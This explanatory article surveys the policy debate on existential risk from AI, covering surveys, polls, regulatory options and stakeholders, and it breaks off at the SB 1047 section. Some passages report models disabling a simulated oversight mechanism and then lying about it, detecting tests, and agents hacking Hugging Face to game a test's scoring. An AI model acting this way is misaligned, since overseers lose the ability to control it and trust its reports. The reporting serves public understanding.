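# Should governments act on existential risk from AI? The policy debate and why industries divide

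## The risk, the possible government responses and the parties to the debate

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems bring about human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A future in which people survive but have no say in what happens to them would count. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm short of extinction, which most laws define by the number of deaths or the amount of damage.

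Worry about existential risk from AI goes back to Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and other founders of computing, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments. Most governments took it up only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they have not agreed on a response. The head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, asked on 30 November 2026 for the US government to have the power to halt development of models too powerful to contain, The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. President Donald Trump had already dismissed the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

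### The argument in outline

The argument concerns frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and the successors that frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind intend to build. It has four steps.

1. AI systems become able to outdo people at planning, persuasion, hacking and research.
2. Some of these systems act on aims that conflict with human interests, or serve people whose aims are harmful.
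3. Nobody can correct or stop them in time.
4. The outcome kills everyone, or shuts people out of decisions about their own future for good.

Bengio and colleagues list the capabilities a system would need to escape control: deceiving its overseers, telling a test from real use, carrying out long plans and copying itself to new hardware. Researchers have seen crude versions of some of these in the laboratory. When told to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. The review, which used evidence published before December 2025, concluded that the systems of that time could not work autonomously for long enough to pose an immediate risk. A later incident casts doubt on that conclusion. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was far from an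 irrecoverable loss of control, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents lose track of longer tasks. Some researchers expect capabilities to grow even faster through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same.

The step about aims concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Alignment can fail by accident, even if the machine hates no one and is not conscious. Developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made the model better at convincing human judges but not more often right. A model may also draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That mistake was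 harmless, but the same kind of fault is a concern in a system that runs a power grid or an AI laboratory.

People's ability to then step in depends partly on where they have deployed the system. A customer-service chatbot has few ways to do damage, while an agent with permission to run code on cloud servers might copy itself. Competing companies have reasons to grant such permissions early. The usual safeguard, testing before release, has become less reliable because models now often detect that they are being tested.

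The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) pointed out that an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems is not necessarily catastrophic, so the claim that it would lead to catastrophe needs a separate argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes scenarios in which people lose control gradually, as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence until people can no longer take it back.

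Experts who reject the argument mostly dispute its steps about capability and correction. Some think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, and others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Bengio and colleagues leave the question open. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may make useless or harmful rules if they act too early but may be too late if they wait for conclusive evidence.

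### Loss of control and deliberate misuse

In a misuse case, an AI system obeys a user who wants to do something terrible, such as create a pathogen or attack a hospital network. In a loss-of-control case, people can no longer correct or stop the system. Public debate conflates the two. When King Charles warned AI executives in Scotland in September 2026 of "existential dangers", he meant the technology falling into the wrong hands. Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν* covered a post from that month in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned that, besides losing control of the future to AI, humanity might see too much power gather around one person or company.

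The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Against misuse, a government can ask companies to refuse certain requests, check who their customers are and guard their models against theft. These measures don't help much if the danger arises inside the company before a model has any customers, so Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants companies to assess risks before each new training run and before they use a model internally, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The two kinds of risk can overlap, since a person might deliberately instruct an AI system to evade control.

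Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, make misuse harder to prevent. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

### The Statement on AI Risk of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single 22-word sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

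More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers initially signed the statement, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). Among them were Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who headed three leading developers of the technology they were warning about. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, but Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with them and led AI research at Meta, did not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlighted the absence of Meta's leaders and listed professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology among the supporters. Elon Musk did not sign either, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), although two months earlier he had signed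 a letter asking for a six-month pause in the largest AI projects.

The organisers deliberately kept the text short. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that they had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". The Columbia Journalism Review observed that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. The statement does not mention loss of control, so a signatory could have been thinking of engineered diseases, runaway machines or both.

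The sentence calls the risk a priority but doesn't propose a policy. Its comparisons don't suggest one either, because governments prepare for pandemics mainly with disease surveillance, vaccines and hospital capacity, but try to prevent nuclear war with deterrence, treaties and inspection. Signatories have since taken different positions, all of them compatible with the sentence. In 2023 Altman favoured government licences and an international agency. By mid-2025 he had softened his position, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, but in September 2026 he supported a slower pace. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who signed, co-sponsored a bill in July 2026 that would make developers keep a means of shutting their systems down. Bill Gates, another signatory, has called for an international organisation to manage the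 technology.

### What governments could do

The proposed measures range roughly from mild to strict, judged by how much they restrict a developer who has done nothing wrong so far.

- Existing law: legislators add nothing, and courts apply the rules on negligence, cybersecurity and damage that already bind every company. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, argued for this in remarks that a Reuters round-up in TimesLIVE collected.
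- Voluntary commitments: companies promise to test their models and publish plans for managing the dangers, and nobody can compel them to keep the promise. Twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025.
- Disclosure: a law obliges developers to make public how they test models and what they do about the risks they find. Amodei proposed a federal rule of this kind in 2025, as CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported. Such a rule forbids no model.
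- Independent audit: outside assessors check a developer's tests and safeguards. An embedded evaluator does so from inside the company, with access like an employee's.
- Liability: a company pays for the harm its system causes. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin sponsored a bill in 2025 that would class AI systems as products, so that injured people could sue over a defect.
- Prior approval: a developer may not release a model, or in stricter versions train one, until an authority has agreed, much as with a new medicine.
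- A slower pace: companies keep building but must wait, or meet safety conditions, between one advance and the next. Amodei wants a gap of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build its successors.
- A pause: development above a certain level stops for a fixed time or until a condition holds. Senator Bernie Sanders wants one to last until a federal regulator exists.
- A ban: the law forbids a class of system altogether. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September 2026 for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which in general usage means AI that surpasses people in nearly all cognitive tasks.
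- An international agreement: states bind one another to some of the above and check that the others comply.

The order is only approximate. Liability leaves a developer free to act, yet the prospect of ruinous damages might deter it more than an audit would. Liability also suits existential risk badly, because courts award damages after the harm, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue or pay. An international agreement may be mild or severe depending on its content. ITIF's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), from a Washington think tank, lists the models then under discussion: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out inspections; the physics laboratory CERN, which conducts shared research; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses evidence.

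Some proposals fall between the entries. The Frontier Act, a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would have the Department of Commerce license independent assessors. Developers would not need permission to begin, but the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order would work for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it would come too late for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. In November 2026, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which would stop short of a ban.

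Most serious proposals combine several measures. Amodei's proposal of 30 November includes risk assessment, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period and a power to block models whose safeguards are too weak for their abilities. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they met every requirement, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further. States' freedom to do so is disputed, because some US politicians want federal law to override state rules altogether (preemption).

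### Training compute as a legal threshold

A law of this kind must define whom it covers. "Dangerous models" is hard to define in a statute because there is no agreed measure of danger, and a developer may not know what a model can do until it has been built. Legislators have therefore often used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and the main Californian bills set theirs at 10^26.

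The first figure is a one followed by 25 zeros, and the second is ten times larger. Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations. A single chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, roughly what a good AI processor from 2022 manages in practice, would need almost 800 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips would need about a month, or nearly ten months to reach 10^26 operations.

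The threshold appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, from the size of the model and the data, so duties can begin early. Outsiders can roughly check it from the number of chips and the electricity they use. The threshold also spares universities and small firms, because a training run of this size is expensive. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

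Training compute is a proxy for capability, and it has become a less accurate one. A growing share of recent improvement has come from refining models after their initial training and from letting them compute for longer when they answer a question. A count of training operations leaves out the computation done at the time of use. Better methods also let developers reach a given ability with fewer operations, so a capable model may fall below a fixed threshold, while cheaper chips push ordinary models above it. Legislators can revise the threshold or add a second test. The Frontier Act, for example, scales its duties to a company's revenue and resources.

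### The parties

Frontier developers train the models at issue, and chip makers, chiefly Nvidia, sell them the processors. Open-weight developers give away their trained models, and investors finance all three groups. Banks, hospitals, manufacturers and other companies use the models. These users are easy to overlook, and the New York Times map of the camps lists executives, financiers and politicians but no bank, hospital or insurer. Researchers supply most of the evidence, and civil society groups campaign on every side.

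Legislators and governments make the rules, and in the United States they disagreed. In November 2026, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump opposed binding limits and could veto a bill. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which leaves the Democrats about 31 representatives and 11 senators short without Republican support. Wiblin, who favours strong rules, thinks narrower measures such as tighter export controls could win that support.

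The New York Times drew its map in September 2026, and the statements that TimesLIVE carried the same month agree with its main lines.

| Party | Broad position in autumn 2026 | Divisions within it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI wanted a slower pace | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted each company to set its own |
| Chip makers | Nvidia opposed new regulation | Eric Xu of Huawei favoured further development, but allowed that US developers may see risks Chinese ones cannot |
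| Open-weight developers | Zuckerberg saw broad access as the safeguard and concentrated power as the danger | He also signalled that Meta may withhold its most powerful models |
| Investors | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed regulation | Others put $81.3 billion, UA.News reported, into the flotation of Anthropic, which asks for it |
| Companies that use AI | No common position | Interests vary by trade |
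| Researchers | Many took extinction seriously, and one resigned from Anthropic with a public warning | Others found such outcomes implausible |
| Civil society | Safety groups pressed for binding rules | ITIF had argued in 2023 for understanding the threat better first |
| US legislators | Members of both parties sponsored bills on audits and shutdown | Senate leader John Thune wanted a "light touch", Sanders a ban |
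| Governments | Trump rejected limits, while the European Commission's president backed calls for a pause | China's state-backed *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China, while its security minister asked for stronger AI security |

Several companies belong in more than one row. Meta trains frontier models and has released open-weight ones. Microsoft develops AI, is OpenAI's partner and sells AI tools to other businesses. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed "deliberate pacing" while urging industry to adopt AI widely. Hassabis, now chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, supported the direction of Amodei's September plan. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has preferred rules for particular uses and has often said the greater danger is missing out on AI's benefits.

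## What researchers, officials and the public believe, and why they disagree

Surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict one another about existential risk, mostly because they used different questions. In one, half the respondents put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. In another, about 3% named existential risk when asked what worried them most. Published researchers answered both surveys between June and December 2024, so changes in the technology cannot explain much of the gap.

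### Two surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, an organisation focused on existential risk, has surveyed people who have published AI papers four times since 2016. One version of a survey question asks how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents answered that version. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

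AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that the median answer had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. Researchers at frontier developers are probably under-represented, since their employers now publish less at these venues.

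*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey run from University College London. The team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers posted online and analysed 4,260 responses, collected between 20 June and 22 July 2024. Instead of requesting probabilities, the survey asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted 3.4% of the answers under existential risk, compared with 10.6% under malicious use, 9.9% under misuse, 8.8% under misinformation and 7.1% under jobs. Asked about AI as a whole, 87% of respondents thought its benefits at least balanced its risks.

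The 3% figure depends on how the team defined its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, although both belong to the argument about existential risk. Together, the three categories cover at most 8.4% of answers, close to the figure for misinformation. The total may be lower because an answer could be counted in more than one category. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam acknowledged that subjective judgement had shaped the categories, most of which she had applied herself, and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". Merging categories would also raise the figures for other concerns. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some kind of bad, excessive or thoughtless use by people.

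### Why the two questions give such different pictures

Respondents to the UCL question could name only their top concern, so a researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe some decades away can still name misinformation, which is already here. Asking for a probability, by contrast, makes every respondent consider extinction, including people who would never have raised it. Someone who has not thought much about the subject may write 5% or 10% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

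In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the same researchers who gave the worst outcomes a median probability of 10% were more worried about misinformation, much as the UCL team found. Of those surveyed, 83% said that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

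Critics of AI Impacts' surveys say the questions promote the idea of an existential threat. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part because many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics declined too, the published figures are too high. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people had misunderstood the method and so underrated its robustness.

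Survey answers depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction varied from 38% to 51%, depending on how AI Impacts asked. Wording affected dates even more. In the 2024 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. One would expect these events to come fairly close together, so the 56-year gap suggests that respondents had no settled forecast. A doubling of the median risk from 5% to 10% deserves similar caution.

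Results also depend on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked attendees a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading developers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says that they are not representative.

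Neither kind of question measures how likely extinction is, and there are no past cases to check such an estimate against. Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" in September 2026, but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and practised forecasters for specific predictions and scores them as events unfold. Its questions include the chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of the world's population, Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reported. A good record on ordinary questions is some reason to trust a forecaster, but nobody knows how much of that skill carries over to an unprecedented event.

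The AI Impacts question also combines two very different outcomes, extinction and permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even the collapse of civilisation need not cause extinction, because people live in widely scattered places and some depend little on modern infrastructure. Extinction would require some further means of killing the survivors, while permanent disempowerment would not. A respondent who answers 10% might mean 9% for disempowerment and 1% for extinction, or the reverse.

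Estimates for lesser catastrophes are much higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. The experts gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, as did more than a million deaths, and headlines about "catastrophic risk" can refer to either.

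We also can't infer which policy a researcher wants from their estimate of the probability of disaster. In 2024, AI Impacts asked survey respondents which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. They were divided, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Far more of them, 72%, supported more research on AI safety.

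### Tools or agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. He asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics, how far they agreed with nine statements. The answers fell into two clusters. People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

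| Statement | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals or drives | 37% |
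| We can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |

If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have thought both that catastrophic risks were overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, because a person can think a risk is exaggerated without thinking it is negligible.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Nearly two-thirds of his respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew the research on supervising systems more capable than people, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

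People who are already worried may instead go on to read this research, which would fit the data equally well. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the view that the risks are overstated, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Field also gave respondents a short text to read, in some cases a vivid warning about the near future, but it barely changed their views. The disagreement seems to be about what kind of thing an advanced AI system will be.

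### The public and local officials

*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares US experts with US adults, using surveys the Pew Research Center ran in the summer and autumn of 2024. Among experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. Just over half of the public was more concerned than excited. More than three-quarters of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, but only 24% of the public did. Job losses worried 56% of the public and 25% of experts.

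The two groups were closer on regulation. Both worried more often about too little regulation than too much, although 62% of the public and 53% of experts had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively. Experts' views may depend partly on where they work. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. Pew's comparison did not cover extinction, so it does not show whether the experts' optimism extends to that risk.

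Local US officials became more supportive of regulating AI after ChatGPT appeared. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, town and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The effects officials most often expected were more surveillance (83%) and more misinformation (69%), and only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI. Local officials do not write federal law, and the results are now more than three years old. Still, the findings suggest that Republican politicians will not necessarily oppose regulation, although politicians who support it in principle may not support a particular bill.

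Recent polls have asked the public directly about extinction. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey for Yahoo News. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* covers a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* covers a survey that Public First conducted for Politico in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain.

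| Pollster | Date and sample | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | October 2025, 1,770 US adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Data for Progress | Published 9 September 2026, over 1,300 likely US voters | The Sanders–Casar plan to pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence for good | 68% in favour, 25% against |
| Public First | 13–15 September 2026, over 2,000 people in each of six countries | A pause to reduce risks, or further development for its benefits | 45–51% for a pause, 31–40% for going on |
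| Public First | As above | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 55–65% at least moderate |

Public First polled people during a week of alarming news. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, had then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). But YouGov had found a majority worried about the destruction of humanity almost a year earlier, so the news cannot have created the fear.

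The polls disagree more about remedies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, which is hard to reconcile with 68% support for a pause and a ban. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Data for Progress described a pause that would last until a regulator was in place, which sounds less drastic than stopping. It also combined the pause and the permanent ban in one question, so people who wanted only one had to accept or reject both. Public First offered no option for a slower pace.

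These polls show that worry is widespread, but not how much people would give up because of it. In the YouGov survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reported that in several of the countries Public First polled, most people would let their own country fall behind in exchange for a safer approach. But nearly half of Trump's voters wanted the United States to keep its lead even if that meant taking risks.

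### Act before the loss

People who want immediate binding limits on AI argue that a catastrophe could be irreversible. Governments usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents. Plane crashes, for example, have made flying safer because investigators could study the wreckage and change the rules. That method fails if the first serious accident leaves nobody able to respond. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" in September 2026 of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Hubinger called the risk from present models low, but his estimate of more than 10% concerned what developers might build next, and a law would have to exist before they built it. Supporters of limits add that an unnecessary law would be a smaller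 mistake than failing to prevent an extinction, because a legislature could repeal the law.

Irreversibility alone is not enough to justify government action, because people can imagine some path to extinction for many technologies, and governments cannot halt all of them. The argument also needs a probability that is more than a guess and a believable account of how the disaster would happen. An account of literal extinction must explain how AI would reach every isolated community. Permanent disempowerment requires less explanation, so the objection is weaker there. Regulation can also be hard to repeal, because a regulator acquires staff and a budget, and established companies may come to like rules that keep smaller rivals out (regulatory capture). Even a temporary delay could lead to deaths if it held back new medicines.

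### Treat AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case against this urgency in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world only as fast as people and institutions can absorb it, and that people can stay in charge. The term covers technologies as important as electricity and the internet. After factories got electric motors, output took decades to rise much because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in hospitals, power grids and other places where mistakes can do serious harm. Such delays would give governments time to notice problems and correct them.

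They also doubt that controlling an AI system requires perfect alignment. Engineers already limit what unreliable software can do by restricting its permissions, monitoring it and building in ways to shut it off. Developers also cannot prevent all misuse through the model itself. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so much of the defence has to sit in spam filters and browsers. The two therefore favour resilience, which means strengthening the systems that would absorb an attack or a failure. They oppose keeping powerful models in a few trusted hands, because this would concentrate power and make each mistake by those few more dangerous.

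O'Donovan and colleagues thought their survey supported this view because respondents worried mainly about how people use AI. That is a lot to infer from a question about one worry, and 51% of the same respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable.

The position's main weakness is that slow adoption protects society only from dangers that arrive through adoption. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal test, without any hospital or bank having adopted them. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, largely to find out how the test would score them. Narayanan and Kapoor's side can answer that the attack killed nobody, that investigators reconstructed it and that better-enforced permissions might have prevented it. All of this is true, but the answer works only if the next failure is also small enough to learn from.

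Recursive self-improvement would strain the position further, because AI systems could then advance inside a laboratory faster than outside institutions could respond. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving system would become a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found it very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible, and 8% not plausible at all, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small, but it is among the few taken after the Hugging Face attack. Rapid progress could also increase lesser dangers. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* expected China and Russia to remain the only authoritarian states among the ten largest economies until 2040. If AI advances rapidly, however, the median expert saw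 a chance of about 25% that two of today's large democracies would also become authoritarian.

### Put present harms first

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published a reply to the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause. DAIR's founder, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, wrote the reply with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds while companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data on a vast scale, flooding the public with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They asked for laws requiring companies to label synthetic media and document their models and training data.

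Their best argument is that warnings about what AI might do to us shift blame from the companies that own it to the technology itself, and let those companies present themselves as concerned onlookers. When a company underpays workers or deploys a biased system, it has made a choice for which a court can hold it accountable. Two-thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for their effects. Present harms also have identifiable victims, so a government can find out whether a law has helped. It can't do this for a law meant to prevent extinction, because the law would seem to work for as long as humanity survived, whether or not it had any effect.

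A government could follow this advice fully without reducing existential risk. Labeling synthetic video, for example, does not stop an AI agent from copying itself to another company's servers. But some measures serve both agendas. Requiring developers to document training helps outside assessors look for both bias and dangerous abilities, and liability applies to many kinds of harm. The two agendas conflict mainly if attention to extinction takes attention away from everything else.

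Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. Their survey experiments, published in 2025, involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other immediate harms, which still concerned them more. The UCL data show a similar pattern among researchers. Those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable mentioned existential risk or alignment more often than those who did not (5% against 1%), but they also mentioned privacy more often (5% against 2%).

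This is good evidence that readers can worry about two things at once, but much weaker evidence about institutions. Legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so one cause may still displace another in ways that an experiment with headlines cannot detect.

### Same values, opposite votes

People can disagree about AI policy even when they all care about both human life and progress, though they often suspect one another of not caring about one or the other. In an illustrative case with invented figures, Anna and Ben sit in the same parliament. Both want to save as many as possible of the 8 billion people now alive, and they must vote on a bill that would make developers wait for approval before training more powerful models.

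Both use the same formula. The number of lives that the bill can expect to save is

chance of catastrophe × share of that chance the bill removes × 8 billion.

They weigh this against the lives lost to delay. They agree that advanced AI would lead to medicines that prevent 10 million deaths a year, so a one-year delay would mean 10 million more deaths. Anna thinks the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 5% and that the bill would reduce that chance by a tenth. Her expected gain is 0.05 × 0.10 × 8 billion, or 40 million lives. Ben could vote the other way even if he disagreed with her about only one number.

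| | Chance of catastrophe | Share the bill removes | Delay | Expected lives saved | Lives lost to delay | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5% | 10% | 1 year | 40 million | 10 million | For |
| Ben, if he doubts the danger | 0.5% | 10% | 1 year | 4 million | 10 million | Against |
| Ben, if he doubts the bill | 5% | 1% | 1 year | 4 million | 10 million | Against |
| Ben, if he expects a longer delay | 5% | 10% | 5 years | 40 million | 50 million | Against |

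Anna would change her vote if she thought that the chance of catastrophe was below 1.25%, that the bill would remove less than 2.5% of that chance, or that the delay would last more than four years. If she also counted the future generations that extinction would prevent, a much smaller chance would be enough for her to support the bill.

A bill can even increase the risk. Suppose Ben thinks it would push development towards less careful companies abroad. Then the more he fears a catastrophe, the more firmly he should oppose the bill. So a high estimate of the risk doesn't commit anyone to a particular law, and the AI Impacts respondents who split evenly over the pace of development weren't necessarily inconsistent.

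Surveyors have asked thousands of people for the first number in the formula, but hardly anyone for the second. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* came closest, because its experts rated each risk again, assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic measures. The number of risks with a more than 10% chance of catastrophe then fell from 18 to five. The experts evidently thought such measures could help a good deal, but they were rating a general package rather than the kind of particular bill a legislator has to vote on.

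## California's vetoed safety bill of 2024, SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care that those models did not cause mass casualties or damage on a similar scale. The bill dealt with catastrophic risk and did not mention extinction. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

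### What the bill required

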